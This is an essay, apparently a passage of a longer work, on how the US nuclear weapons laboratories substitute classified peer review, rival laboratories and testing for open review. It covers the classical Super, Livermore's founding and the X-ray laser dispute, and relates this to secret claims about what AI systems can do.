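# Scientific review under classification in the US nuclear weapons laboratories, and what it offers secret claims about dangerous AI

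## What secrecy takes away from scientific review

Scientists in the United States have designed nuclear weapons since 1943 without being free to publish how the weapons work. Three government laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, do the scientific and engineering work. Their staff cannot show a design to the wider scientific community, so over the decades they and the government have built substitutes: a second design laboratory to compete with the first, review across laboratories, panels of outside scientists with security clearances, and a signed yearly judgement on each type of warhead. Until 1992 the designers could also check a design by exploding a device. The United States stopped nuclear test explosions that year, and the laboratories have since had to rely on review for much of the assurance that the tests had given them.

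A similar problem now exists in artificial intelligence, where developers and governments state what a system can or cannot do but withhold the tests behind those statements. Whether the nuclear laboratories' substitutes for open review could make such statements believable depends on what each one replaces, so this section starts with ordinary open science.

### How open science catches error

When a physicist publishes a result, anyone can read and criticise it without an invitation, and anyone with the equipment can repeat the measurement. Much of the motive for publishing is reputation. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a history of the American rules on nuclear secrecy, notes that whoever publishes a discovery first generally gets all the credit, while later criticism establishes whether the discovery is correct. Manley (1950), in *Secret science*, described science as traditionally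 open, and named criticism and comment alongside the free exchange of information.

The early history of nuclear fission shows how other laboratories can check published results and how secrecy can prevent this. In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann showed in Berlin that neutrons split the uranium nucleus. Laboratories in other countries soon confirmed the result and measured the energy released. By early 1940 physicists in the United States had begun to withhold fission papers for fear of a German bomb. One of those papers reported how weakly carbon absorbs neutrons, which made graphite an excellent moderator (the material that slows neutrons in a reactor). German scientists, who could not see that result, got similar measurements wrong and turned to heavy water, of which they never had enough.

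Secrecy can hinder the side that imposes it as well as its intended target. Leo Szilard, the physicist who had pressed hardest for the voluntary silence, told the Senate in December 1945 that this had happened in the United States. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* records his claim that the Americans should have realised in the autumn of 1940 that they could produce enough light uranium for bombs. He said they missed it because each group knew only its own part of the work, and that they learned it in mid-1941 from British scientists who were free to combine what they knew. Szilard thought that without the delay the United States would probably have had a bomb before the invasion of Europe. That judgement is his own, and he was not a neutral witness on Army secrecy.

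Classification rules out open publication entirely, at least for weapon design, and with it replication by strangers. Critics are no longer freely chosen, because someone in authority picks them from a short list of people with permission to read the work. Reputation still matters, but within a smaller group. Westwick (2000), in *Secret Science*, describes a "classified community" in the national laboratories, with its own secret conferences, publications and interlocking committees, where a scientist could presumably make a name. That name counted for less outside the community. An account on the website of the Los Alamos Study Group, an advocacy group, describes academics who refused to send preprints of their articles to people doing classified research.

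In *Removing Knowledge* (2004), the historian of science Peter Galison argues that billions of dollars went to secret projects that could not have survived open international review, such as the atomic airplane and the X-ray laser. This is plausible but still needs a detailed case to support it, because open projects also fail expensively and Galison does not compare the two. Even if he is right, it doesn't follow that the laboratories should simply publish their work. A 1970 task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, thought the government could cut classified scientific and technical information by perhaps 90 percent, but it also thought classification was most worthwhile for work close to design and production, which includes warhead design.

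### Restricted Data, clearance and need-to-know

Nuclear weapons information in the United States is "born secret", whereas for most other secrets an official has to decide that the information deserves protection. It belongs to a legal category called Restricted Data, which Congress created in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. According to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* entry, the category covers all information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of the special nuclear material that goes into them, and the use of that material to produce energy, except what the government has declassified or removed from the category. The American Physical Society's *Secrecy and Physics* recounts that the bill as first submitted left information open unless someone classified it, and that the act President Truman signed reversed this default. Galison gives the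 example of a person with no clearance who writes down a new idea for a hydrogen bomb and may not lawfully possess the page.

To read Restricted Data, a person must have a security clearance, which is the government's finding that he or she can be trusted with it, and a need to know. The wartime Manhattan Project set two rules for need to know, which *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* quotes: a person must need the information for the job, and may have only as much of it as the job requires. Here, a cleared reader is someone who meets both conditions, clearance and need to know, for a particular piece of work. A written objection to a weapon design is itself information about weapon design, so the critic can show it only to other cleared readers.

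Need-to-know rules also limit what cleared people can tell one another. In 1945 the chemist Harold Urey told the Senate about the Oak Ridge plant that did the final enrichment of uranium. He said that only a chance visit by a Los Alamos scientist had alerted its staff to the danger of an accidental chain reaction in their solutions. This may not be quite accurate. The history that reports his testimony also gives a later account in which the staff already knew of the danger and had designed for it, and measurements showed that the original equipment would have been safe. Nobody had planned for the visitor to check the plant, but he did persuade the staff to adopt a larger safety margin.

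### The laboratories and the warhead

A committee of scientists and managers, all with security clearances, studied review at the three laboratories. Congress ordered the study, and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for the stockpile, sponsored it. The committee's report, the National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015), also describes how the laboratories divide the work. Los Alamos, founded in New Mexico in 1943, and Livermore, founded in California in 1952 as its rival, are the design laboratories, and each designs the nuclear part of its own warheads. Sandia, which grew out of a division of Los Alamos and became a separate laboratory in 1949, designs the non-nuclear parts, such as the radar and the system that arms and fires the weapon. It opened a branch next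 to Livermore in 1956 so that each design laboratory had a Sandia team to work with.

The nuclear explosive package is the part of a warhead that produces the nuclear explosion. In a thermonuclear weapon, it has two stages. A fission explosion in the first stage, the primary, gives off radiation that compresses and ignites a separate component holding thermonuclear fuel. The pit is the plutonium core of the primary. When the government released the bare fact of the two stages in 1979, it added a note, which Galison reproduces, that "Any elaboration of this statement will be classified."

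The division of labour determines which laboratories can still check their work by full testing. Sandia still tests its components and flies whole warheads with a mock nuclear package inside. Los Alamos and Livermore have had no full test of a nuclear explosive package since 1992, so they rely on old test data, experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, computer simulations, and review of each other's work.

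### Peers and experts

People in the laboratories use "review" for anything from a chat with a colleague to a formal inquiry, so the National Academies committee had to distinguish the kinds of review before making any judgments. It defined traditional peer review as review by people who are independent of the work but could have done it themselves. Outside expert reviewers know some or all of the technical components, usually come from outside the laboratories, and may have spent their careers in another discipline. The committee's example of expert review is JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists who advise the government. JASON's reviewers have the clearances but are not peers, because they could not themselves do the work they review.

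An expert reviewer can check a calculation, but a peer can start again from the same requirement with other tools and see whether the answer comes out the same. Los Alamos and Livermore can do this for each other because they use different computer codes and different models of how plutonium behaves under pressure. The National Academies committee found that when their simulations agree, both laboratories tend to trust the result. When the simulations disagree, they look for the reason. This check depends on the laboratories' methods staying different, since a shared mistake would also produce agreement.

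If Livermore wrote an analysis, its only full American peers work at Los Alamos, and there is no third laboratory to settle a disagreement. Sandia has no full counterpart in the United States, and in *Effective System Engineering Peer Reviews*, a Sandia presentation, Artery, Drewien and colleagues list "limited independent technical resources" among the conditions they work under. Each laboratory takes part in about 800 weapons-related reviews a year, by the National Academies committee's rough count, and about half of them are internal. Reviews are frequent, but few people could have done the work under review and had no part in it. A new group of critics can't learn the field from the literature, as it could in an open field, because reading it requires a clearance and an approved reason, so the supply of peers is more or less whatever the government pays for.

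Reviewers from outside a field can catch errors that peers miss. Sandia's staff and in-house reviews once missed a mathematical error in a safety signal, part of the system that arms and fires a weapon. Someone from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment who had not worked on weapons systems found the error, and the Air Force made changes to deal with it. The National Academies committee concluded from cases like this that a group made up only of insiders may be too close to a technology to recognise its subtle weaknesses.

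The committee found few examples of review leading to a major change of course. It attributed this partly to laboratory teams getting things right most of the time. It also thought that much of the benefit comes before a review, when designers preparing for it recalculate everything and notice their own mistakes. The committee looked for cases in which review had failed to find a problem and found no clear one. I would not rely heavily on this last finding, because the laboratories arranged the speakers and topics for the committee's visits, and since 1992 there has been no nuclear test to expose an error that every reviewer missed.

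### Who has to believe a secret result

Cleared scientists at the laboratories can read the work, dispute it and sometimes redo it. Cleared officials may lawfully see the details, but most of them could not repeat the calculation, and they have to decide whether to spend money or change a weapon based on it. The public, including every physicist without a clearance, sees at most a summary.

An arrangement can work for one of these audiences and fail for another. Some reviews succeeded scientifically but did not lead to the changes they recommended. The National Academies committee heard of cases in which reviewers identified a problem and proposed a remedy, but the Air Force or Navy did not adopt it, perhaps because of cost or other priorities.

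For years, Livermore described its progress on laser fusion only in general terms because the details were relevant to weapons. According to Physics Today's *Veil of Secrecy is Lifted from Parts of Livermore’s Laser Fusion Program* (1994), researchers in Japan, Germany and elsewhere got a closer look only after the Department of Energy decided in December 1993 to declassify parts of the work. Until then, even the best fusion specialists abroad could not judge experiments that cleared colleagues could. Voters are even less able to judge secret work, and *Security Classification of Information* lists the loss of informed public judgement on policies and officials among the drawbacks of classification.

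Readers without a clearance cannot fully check the 2015 National Academies study, just as they cannot fully check the work it reviewed. Its committee held classified sessions where it needed them, then told the public that peer review at the laboratories was mostly "healthy and robust". These readers get short descriptions of the cases and have to decide how far to trust the committee. The committee also hoped its recommendations would instil confidence in "all stakeholders (including adversaries)". A deterrent has to convince foreign governments that will never see the classified evidence.

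### Two kinds of claim

The claims an audience has to believe also vary. A demonstration can largely settle whether a design will work, and the National Academies committee called a nuclear test in some sense the ultimate peer review of a design. One success is little evidence that a design is safe or that an analysis is sound, because those claims cover every fire, dropped bomb and ageing part that might matter, and somebody has to look for the failure that nobody has thought of.

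The Sandia error was of this sort. A nuclear test would have shown whether the weapon exploded, but it would not have checked the mathematics behind the weapon's safety signal. The National Academies committee said more generally that nuclear testing would have found few, if any, of the problems in its examples. The two kinds of claim can be hard to tell apart. "This warhead will still work in thirty years" is a prediction, but no one can test it until the warhead has aged, so the evidence for it has to come from a search for things that might go wrong.

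Both kinds occur in AI. A secret capability claim is a statement that an AI system can or cannot do something dangerous, made while the supporting tests or results are withheld. Suppose a company announces that its new model cannot help an untrained person make a dangerous virus, but withholds the test questions and the model's answers because they might help someone make one. The company's researchers may have good grounds for the statement, and officials who have read the results may accept it, but everyone else has only the statement. It is also a safety claim, which is hard to prove because a model that gave no useful help on a hundred questions might give it on the next one, or to a more skilful questioner. A claim that the model *can* give such help would be easier to establish, since a single successful trial in front of competent witnesses would nearly prove it.

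## 1943 to 1992: two rival laboratories, with nuclear tests as the deciding evidence

### Open talk inside the fence

Scientists at wartime Los Alamos could not publish openly, so they relied on conversation instead. General Leslie Groves, the Army officer in charge of the Manhattan Project, wanted each scientist to know only what the job required. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed Los Alamos, thought nobody could invent a bomb that way. Under their compromise, the Army isolated the site, censored the mail and restricted travel, but scientists inside the fence could discuss nearly everything with one another. Oppenheimer also held a regular colloquium where the scientific staff heard how the entire project was progressing, including the parts that were going badly. Groves considered the colloquium a security risk but let it continue.

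Oppenheimer was strict about keeping secrets from outsiders. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *80 years of nuclear secrets* (2023) reproduces a memo in which he stressed the importance of guarding classified information. Within the laboratory, the colloquium was partly for morale, on the theory that people work harder on something they understand. It also let people working on one part of the bomb spot mistakes in another part or suggest ideas for it. Szilard had complained that need-to-know rules prevented this kind of exchange elsewhere in the project.

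In 1944 the laboratory badly needed ideas from other fields. MacKenzie (1996) tells the story in a chapter of *Knowing Machines* written with Graham Spinardi. The physicists had planned to fire one piece of plutonium into another, as in a gun. That spring they learned that plutonium from reactors gave off far more stray neutrons than their first tiny samples had, so a gun bomb would probably go off too early and fizzle. They turned to implosion, in which explosives squeeze the plutonium from all sides. This required understanding how materials flow under pressure, but most of them were nuclear physicists. Much of their physical understanding of implosion reportedly came from discussions with Geoffrey Taylor, a British specialist in fluids. There is no evidence that the colloquium itself was responsible, but strict need-to-know rules would have made such help harder to get.

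Open talk became harder as the laboratory grew. The first plan, in 1942, was for six theoretical physicists, twelve experimentalists, and their assistants. Less than three years later the technical staff had grown to about 3,000, and managers had to give most newcomers narrow tasks.

Groves was also right about the risk. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British mission, gave a Soviet courier a description and detailed diagram of the plutonium bomb. Stricter rules might have kept some of this from him, but not all of it, because he had worked on the core of the weapon himself and needed to know about it.

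### The classical Super

Open discussion inside Los Alamos did not always end weak ideas quickly. In 1942 Enrico Fermi suggested that a fission bomb might be hot enough to start fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Edward Teller was the main champion of the resulting concept, the "classical Super", which never worked. Fitzpatrick (1999) recounts in the concluding chapter of *Igniting the Light Elements*, a history of the hydrogen bomb project, that it nevertheless made up almost all of the laboratory's work on fusion weapons until 1951.

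Whether the Super would work depended on two calculations. The first was how much tritium, a rarer and more easily ignited form of hydrogen, the designers would have to add to get the deuterium burning. The second was whether the burning would then spread through the rest of the deuterium or die out. Scientists ran a first version of the problem in 1945 and 1946 on ENIAC, one of the earliest electronic computers. The results were inconclusive, and people interpreted them differently. Participants at a conference on the Super were cautiously optimistic, and some of the staff left believing that a few hundred grams of tritium would be enough.

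In 1950 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, his wife Françoise, Cornelius Everett and others worked through the ignition problem by hand. They concluded that tritium was a far more serious obstacle than the laboratory had assumed. A group under the Evanses then simulated the same problem on ENIAC. Fitzpatrick writes that this second calculation seems to have convinced most people who examined it that there was no practical way to ignite the Super. Teller and the physicist John Wheeler remained unconvinced.

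This was good review by most standards. Colleagues who could have done the original work repeated it, and a second group then checked their results with a different tool. The results were still not a proof, because no computer of the time could handle every effect in the device or treat it in more than one dimension. The exact amount of tritium therefore remained unknown. John von Neumann thought people with desk calculators could solve the full problem, but estimated that it would take a hundred or more of them several years.

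The check came eight years after Fermi's suggestion, and historians disagree about why. Chuck Hansen, who wrote a long history of American weapons, blamed Teller's "single-minded obsession" for crowding out other ideas. He also pointed to poor measurements of the fusion reactions and to weak computers. Fitzpatrick objects to the idea of a "delay", because it assumes a normal speed for inventing a hydrogen bomb. She says nobody can prove that Teller was the main obstacle, and she stresses the shortage of staff, housing and tritium in a laboratory that had to put fission bombs first. Her caution about blaming one man seems right, but her own evidence shows how few people could have objected. Hardly anyone worked on the theory full time, and the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over the bomb programme from the Army, did not even tell its military liaison bodies about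 the research. If the research had been open, outside scientists might have criticised it without the Commission having to house or pay them.

One group of cleared outsiders did question whether the Super was technically sound. The General Advisory Committee, a panel of eminent scientists who advised the Commission, chaired by Oppenheimer, raised its doubts in the autumn of 1949, just after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. President Truman announced in January 1950 that work on the hydrogen bomb would go ahead. The committee's doubts about the Super were well founded, as the hand calculations soon suggested, but they did not apply to every possible hydrogen bomb. Early in 1951 Ulam and Teller proposed a different arrangement, which compressed the fusion fuel as well as heating it. Los Alamos exploded a device based on it, code-named Mike, in November 1952.

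### The argument over a second laboratory

Teller thought Los Alamos had neglected the hydrogen bomb, and he campaigned for a second laboratory, with strong support from the Air Force. The National Academies committee that studied peer review also gives a more general reason for having two laboratories. Designers do better work when equally skilled people challenge them, and two groups are less likely than one to share a blind spot. The history of the Super fits this argument fairly well, since one idea had dominated one laboratory for most of a decade.

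The General Advisory Committee opposed the plan, mainly because good physicists were scarce. A new laboratory would compete with Los Alamos for them and might take some of its staff. It could also damage morale there just when the hydrogen bomb had begun to look feasible. The committee thought the quickest way to the weapon was to strengthen Los Alamos.

The committee discussed the second laboratory when it met in December 1951. Oppenheimer's written summary for the Commission's chairman, Gordon Dean, left that discussion out, according to the notes for chapter fourteen of *Brotherhood of the Bomb*. The omission may have been innocent, but in a secret programme few people could compare such a summary with what the committee had said.

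That same month Thomas Murray, one of the five commissioners, approached Ernest Lawrence, who ran the University of California's Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley. *Creating the Nuclear Weapons Laboratory at Livermore* (Hacker 1993) explains why this broke the deadlock. Lawrence was already using a former naval air station at Livermore, where a contractor was building a giant particle accelerator for him. He also had a team of young physicists, led by Hugh Bradner and Herbert York, who had measured the temperature of a fusion reaction for Los Alamos in a 1951 nuclear test. Oppenheimer and Dean, the two leading opponents, both later testified that the available staff and site had helped to change their minds. This suggests that the objection about scarce people was sincere, since it weakened once the people were available. Pressure from Teller's allies also mattered, and by early 1952 the Commission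 could no longer resist it.

Livermore opened in September 1952 with York in charge. The National Academies committee says the government chartered it to pursue designs deliberately different from those of Los Alamos. Hacker, Livermore's own historian, worked from documents of the time and describes a vaguer mission. York's first formal plan called for a staff of 81 who would mostly support Los Alamos with measurements and, in the longer run, also contribute to new ideas. Neither the university nor the Commission put much effort into a mission statement. The picture of two competing laboratories checking each other is therefore partly hindsight. The government set up Livermore under political pressure as a small laboratory to help Los Alamos, and it became a rival within a few years.

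### Livermore's first tests

Livermore's first three nuclear tests failed. The first, code-named Ruth, took place on 31 March 1953 on top of a 300-foot steel tower. A successful explosion would have vaporised the tower, but more than half of it was left standing. MacKenzie reports that Livermore staff tried to pull down the remains with a Jeep, but Los Alamos photographers got there first. The second test, Ray, fizzled eleven days later. According to a legend repeated in Livermore's own illustrated history, Ray's designers had chosen a tower only 100 feet high to make sure that nothing would remain of it. In April 1954 the laboratory tested its first hydrogen bomb, Koon, which yielded 100 kilotons (the equivalent of 100,000 tons of TNT), a tenth of the megaton its designers had expected.

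The National Academies committee treats these failures as evidence that Livermore was taking a fresh look at weapon design. That is partly right, because the laboratory had chosen not to copy Los Alamos. But failures caused by inexperience would have looked much the same to an outsider, and Hacker describes novices reworking ideas that Los Alamos had passed over. Livermore's first success came in March 1955.

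The tests made it impossible to hide the failures from anyone with a clearance. A laboratory could argue about why a device had fizzled, but it could not claim that it had worked. But Hacker found that the failures hardly affected Livermore's growth. By September 1954, before any of its designs had succeeded, the laboratory had well over a thousand employees and a budget of $14 million, twice the previous year's.

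### From military requirement to selection

In a typical competition, the armed forces asked for a warhead of a certain size, weight and explosive power, usually for a particular missile. Los Alamos designed one with Sandia's staff in Albuquerque, and Livermore designed another with the Sandia branch next door. Engineers built prototypes, test crews exploded them, and the government chose one laboratory's design for production. The National Academies count more than 50 formal competitions between the two design laboratories during the Cold War. When a device performed worse than expected in a test, the three laboratories shared the results and looked for the flaw together, so the losing laboratory could learn something too.

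Competition could push designers further than they wanted to go, as it did with the warhead for the Polaris submarine missile. In the summer of 1956 the Navy sponsored a study of submarine warfare at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, and asked whether anyone could make a small, light warhead of about one megaton. Teller later said that everyone at the meeting, including the Los Alamos representatives, called this impossible in the near future, and that he then promised Livermore would deliver one in five years. He recalled that "people's hair stood on end" when he got home and told his colleagues.

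Livermore kept the promise. Its designs did well in Nevada tests in 1957, and by the end of that year the Secretary of Defense had moved deployment forward from 1965 to 1960. Designers made further advances in the summer of 1958 and confirmed them in Pacific tests, a few months before a three-year pause in testing began. In May 1962 the submarine *Ethan Allen* fired a Polaris missile with a live warhead, which exploded as planned. Most nuclear tests involved only the nuclear explosive package, so this trial was unusually complete.

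Teller was a famous optimist, and he comes out well in his own account. Even so, the case shows why the armed forces could risk listening to optimists while nuclear testing continued. If Livermore had been wrong, a test would have exposed the failure within a few years and the Navy could have gone back to its earlier plan, whether or not the sceptics from Los Alamos had won the argument at Woods Hole.

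### What a test could settle

The United States carried out 1,032 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992, or about 22 a year, and 815 of them were underground. With test results as evidence, the two design laboratories had less need to review each other's work. The National Academies committee found that reviews between them were less frequent and less formal than they later became, and tended to follow a failed test. The staff of each laboratory checked their own designs and computer codes as well as they could, then learned from the test whether they were right.

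The committee calls test results "definitive", but the designers whom MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed were less sure. The two sociologists spoke to nearly fifty current and retired members of the laboratories, on unclassified matters only, and learned that the measured power of an explosion almost never matched the prediction exactly. Designers considered a prediction "pretty good" if it was within 25 percent of the result. They then adjusted the code to fit the measurement, and they would not use a new code until it reproduced the results of past tests.

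A code could also give the right answer for the wrong reason. Most measurements were totals for the whole explosion, and several different models could produce the same total. One designer pointed out that a model might fit one set of circumstances and be completely wrong for another, without anyone knowing which circumstances those were. Designers could not use instruments to find out which model was right, because a device would not work with sensors placed where they most wanted them. The laboratories used between 10 and 30 percent of their tests to investigate such questions rather than to try out a weapon.

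So a test was excellent evidence that a particular device worked on a particular day, but weaker evidence that its designers understood it. This mattered less while they could order another test whenever a new design behaved oddly or an old one had aged. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that the interviews are biased. Some of the designers' testimony was part of a long campaign against a test ban, and people whose jobs depended on tests had reason to stress how little they could predict without them.

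Even in those years, nuclear tests could not cover the many small decisions that went into a stockpile. Parts got nicked and scratched in the factory, and throwing away or fully testing every damaged part would have cost too much. The production plants sent a report on each one to the design laboratory, where designers decided whether the defect mattered. In the late 1980s, Livermore's designers handled about 150 to 200 of these reports a month for each weapon system.

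### A closed scientific community

Decisions like these depended on the experience of a small group. One of MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees thought the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, and eighty at most when numbers peaked around 1976. Another put the late-1980s figure at about forty at Livermore and thirty at Los Alamos. A new designer with a suitable physics degree took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully.

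New designers learned by apprenticeship, taking their calculations to senior colleagues who told them which results to trust. The senior designers passed on what MacKenzie and Spinardi call tacit knowledge, meaning skill that nobody has managed to write down completely, such as how to ride a bicycle. One designer tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook and gave up because the subject was "too dynamic".

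This matters for review because a critic who has only the documents may not be able to judge the work. MacKenzie and Spinardi look for evidence in the history of other countries' bombs. Soviet scientists had Fuchs's diagram and still needed four years to copy the American design. The British needed five, although more than twenty of their people had worked at Los Alamos. Both efforts took longer than the Manhattan Project.

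The comparison is suggestive but not conclusive, because the Soviet Union had to build an entire atomic industry and Britain had less money and fewer skilled workers to spare. As the authors admit, the first tests of the other nuclear powers all seem to have succeeded, while Livermore's first tests fizzled despite its full access to Los Alamos's written records. Livermore was trying something new, though, and bad feeling between the laboratories made it harder for its staff to learn from Los Alamos in person. The designers' accounts are better evidence that documents were not enough, especially for the most compact modern warheads, where small changes could make a large difference.

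The community also had its secret conferences and publications, and Westwick sees the scientists' acceptance of secrecy as a pragmatic and patriotic adjustment to the Cold War. *Classified and Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information (UCNI)*, a factsheet from the Energy Department's information office, OSTI, lists journal articles and conference papers among the classified products of government-funded research and notes that qualified requesters can get search results. Defence research more widely also had classified journals, including the *Journal of Defense Research*, which was sponsored by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, and began in 1969 as the successor to a journal on missile defence. The Federation of American Scientists (2010) obtained the contents list for the journal's first ten years and noted that most of the articles still seemed to be classified and that most of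 the authors' names were unfamiliar.

Like an open journal, a secret one gives an author a lasting record and readers at other institutions, but it cannot reach critics whom nobody thought to give a security clearance. Fewer than a hundred people fully understood weapon design, and a designer's reputation probably depended more on immediate colleagues and test results than on publications.

Those colleagues could be harsh. No design went into production without extensive peer review, and designers competed fiercely for places on the test schedule. In the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson recalls arriving in Livermore as a graduate student in 1987 to study its scientists. A designer there told him that perhaps one proposal in twenty reached the schedule, and that he had seen men in tears over the response to theirs. Reviewers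 had to be selective because tests were expensive. They also had reason to judge honestly, because a bad design they approved would fail its test in front of everyone.

Testing also shaped how the laboratories trained their staff. Gusterson (2005), in *A Pedagogy of Diminishing Returns*, calls testing their central experimental practice. He found that training became longer and more formal as the laboratories aged and then lost testing, and that staff wrote down more of what they knew. He thinks the new knowledge also became less substantial. Review may therefore not have improved, even though a written method is easier to criticise than a senior designer's instinct.

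### What the rivalry cost

The National Academies committee strongly endorsed design competition. It credited the rivalry with much smaller and lighter warheads, which could fit on submarine missiles, and with safety improvements such as an explosive that is hard to set off by accident. These were real achievements, and the Polaris story makes it plausible that competition sped some of them up. But the committee relied on discussions with laboratory experts and its own members' experience, and nobody can know what a single laboratory would have produced during the Cold War.

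It is doubtful that competition between the laboratories gave America the hydrogen bomb sooner, although a Washington Monthly article on the weapons complex reports that historians say it did. Los Alamos built the hydrogen device Mike and exploded it two months after Livermore opened, before Livermore had tested anything. Teller's campaign may have put pressure on Los Alamos, but the new laboratory's designs came too late to help. Los Alamos staff resented for years that Livermore received so much of the credit.

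The most obvious cost was duplication. The government paid for two sets of designers and for a second Sandia site to work with them. At times the second team had too little to do, and Sandia moved some work from Albuquerque to California so that the California staff would not lose their skills. The money also paid for peer review, because the work was secret and only the second team could repeat what the first had done. The spending can still look like waste, and the Washington Monthly article reports that some members of a later government task force privately favoured merging the two design laboratories.

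Rivalry also rewarded bold promises. Teller's offer to the Navy turned out well, but any laboratory that wanted a contract had reason to make a similar one, and most officials who heard such offers could not check the physics. Testing limited the damage from these promises when the laboratories could build and explode a warhead within a few years. It offered less protection when a weapon was decades from completion, as Livermore's X-ray laser was in the 1980s.

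The last drawback, which is harder to measure, is that the people best able to criticise a design worked for the laboratory that wanted to beat it. Late in the Cold War, Los Alamos and Livermore competed to design the W88, a compact warhead for submarine missiles, and the government chose the Los Alamos design. Livermore scientists then reviewed it. The Washington Monthly article says they judged the design unsafe and advised against building it, "wrongly as it turned out", and that Los Alamos took this as an insult.

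It is unclear what could have shown that the reviewers were wrong. A nuclear test could not have settled a question of safety, and even a design with a small chance of disaster would probably go decades without an accident. The magazine's verdict may be correct, but it is one short remark in an article about something else, and the review was secret.

Livermore's interest in the outcome does not prove that its criticism was unfair. Los Alamos had just as much reason to find fault with the X-ray laser, and in that case the critics were right. A competitor will look for faults that friendly colleagues might prefer not to see. Gusterson used this in his own research. He told the Washington Monthly that he would ask people at Los Alamos what was wrong with Livermore's giant fusion laser, and people at Livermore what was wrong with a Los Alamos project. He learned more that way than either laboratory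 would have told him about itself, but he still had to work out how much of the criticism came from rivalry.

Officials had the same difficulty with the W88, with higher stakes and no third design laboratory to ask. The government built the warhead.

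## The 1980s: the X-ray laser and the failure to correct secret claims

Livermore's X-ray laser was a proposed weapon that would use a nuclear explosion in space to shoot down missiles. The explosion would power a cluster of lasers, and in the instant before it destroyed them, each would fire a beam of X-rays at a target perhaps thousands of kilometres away. Air absorbs X-rays, so the beams could only reach missiles that had left the atmosphere. In March 1983 President Reagan announced that the United States would look for a defence against missiles, which led to a research programme called the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), soon nicknamed "Star Wars". That December a news item from the American Institute of Physics (AIP) described the X-ray laser as a possible defence against a salvo of some 1,000 missiles.

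Livermore first tried the idea in an underground nuclear test in 1978, but the instruments failed. A test in November 1980 seemed to work. The instruments failed again in March 1983, and a repeat that December appeared to show a working laser.

These results were harder to interpret than those of the 1950s. When Livermore's first bomb fizzled, anyone could see the tower still standing. In an X-ray laser test, the bomb exploded whether or not the laser worked, and the only evidence of a beam was what the instruments recorded before the blast destroyed them. If the scientists misunderstood an instrument, they could misjudge the weapon, and they could not tell from the explosion that they were wrong.

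### "Ready for engineering"

By 1983 Edward Teller no longer had a management role at Livermore, but he was a consultant there and had access to the White House. On 22 December, six days after the latest test, he wrote to George Keyworth, the president's science adviser, that three quantities measured in a nuclear test were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions, and that in his opinion the laser was ready for engineering. The disputed wording appears in *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988), the unclassified version of an inquiry by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits government programmes for Congress.

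Roy Woodruff, the associate director in charge of the programme, thought both statements were wrong. Within a week he had drafted a letter to Keyworth that changed the first phrase to "solid qualitative agreement". The change mattered because Livermore judged its understanding of the laser by how well its computer models predicted test results. "Quantitative" meant that the results were close to the prediction and "qualitative" that they were less close, though GAO found no agreement at the laboratory on how close the results had to be for quantitative agreement. Woodruff also wanted to tell Keyworth that the laser was not ready for engineering, because no one could judge whether a weapon was feasible until critical physics experiments had been done. George Miller, who later succeeded him, agreed and told GAO that the laser was still not ready in 1988.

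Roger Batzel, Livermore's director, said he would prefer that Woodruff not send the letter, and Woodruff did not send it. Batzel reasoned that Keyworth would not be misled. Keyworth had led the physics division at Los Alamos, had attended briefings on the laser, and knew Teller as a "technical optimist".

White House papers suggest that Batzel was right about Keyworth. The Reagan Library's *Teller, Edward Meeting with Poindexter 11/29/1983* (1983) includes a memo Keyworth wrote a month before Teller's letter, warning a colleague that Teller's commitment to X-ray lasers "tends to constrain his objectivity". A National Security Council staff member wrote of Teller's "obsession" with the lasers, but added that officials should hear him out because his public backing for missile defence was essential. Both men discounted what Teller said because they knew his temperament. That gave them some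 protection against his optimism, but no way to tell which of his statements about a secret test was wrong.

Woodruff eventually reached Keyworth. On 13 January 1984 he sent Keyworth and other officials a memorandum on the programme, and in February he met Keyworth briefly and, by his own account, clarified Teller's letter. The memorandum slightly weakens Woodruff's complaint, because in it he described two of the three measured quantities as being in "excellent quantitative agreement with predictions", which was at least as strong as Teller's phrase, and used "qualitative" only for the third. But he also wrote that nobody could yet determine whether an X-ray laser weapon was feasible, which mattered more to an official deciding what to build.

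### A weapon the size of a desk

In 1984 theoretical calculations at Livermore led to a new version of the laser, Super-Excalibur, whose beams were meant to be far brighter than those of the original design, Excalibur. By the end of the year scientists had begun experiments on possible components but had not conducted a nuclear test of the concept.

On 28 December 1984 Teller described an X-ray laser weapon in letters to Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, and Paul Nitze, an arms control negotiator. He told McFarlane that with moderate support and "considerable luck" Livermore might achieve it in principle within a few years. He wrote to Nitze that a single module "the size of an executive desk" could potentially shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force, if the missiles flew into its field of view.

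The timing was deliberate. Nitze (1985), in *Memorandum of a Telephone Conversation*, records a call in which Teller worried that Nitze's coming trip with the Secretary of State would limit what Livermore could do. Teller mentioned developments in the near future, which he said meant three years when Nitze asked. He added that information about them was not readily available in Washington, and that Lowell Wood, a younger Livermore physicist and Teller's protégé, could bring a classified letter. Nitze had "high confidence" in Wood and agreed to see him on 2 January. An official preparing for arms talks was therefore about to learn of a possible breakthrough from its two keenest supporters, and he had few other sources to consult.

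Woodruff drafted another correction, dated 31 January 1985. He wrote that at current funding Livermore would not reach even the original Excalibur brightness in that century. With about $150 million a year for several years, he wrote, it could do so in the foreseeable future, but a complete weapon would take several billion dollars and more years after that. He added that Livermore had neither the understanding nor the data to put numbers on the desk-sized module, and that ever building something close to it was "not impossible, but very unlikely."

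Batzel again preferred that Woodruff not send the letter. He told GAO that he had no problem with the technical comments, but that Woodruff was in effect asking Nitze for money, and budget requests should go through the Department of Energy. That is a reasonable objection to a few sentences of the letter, but it doesn't explain why Woodruff could not have cut them and sent the rest.

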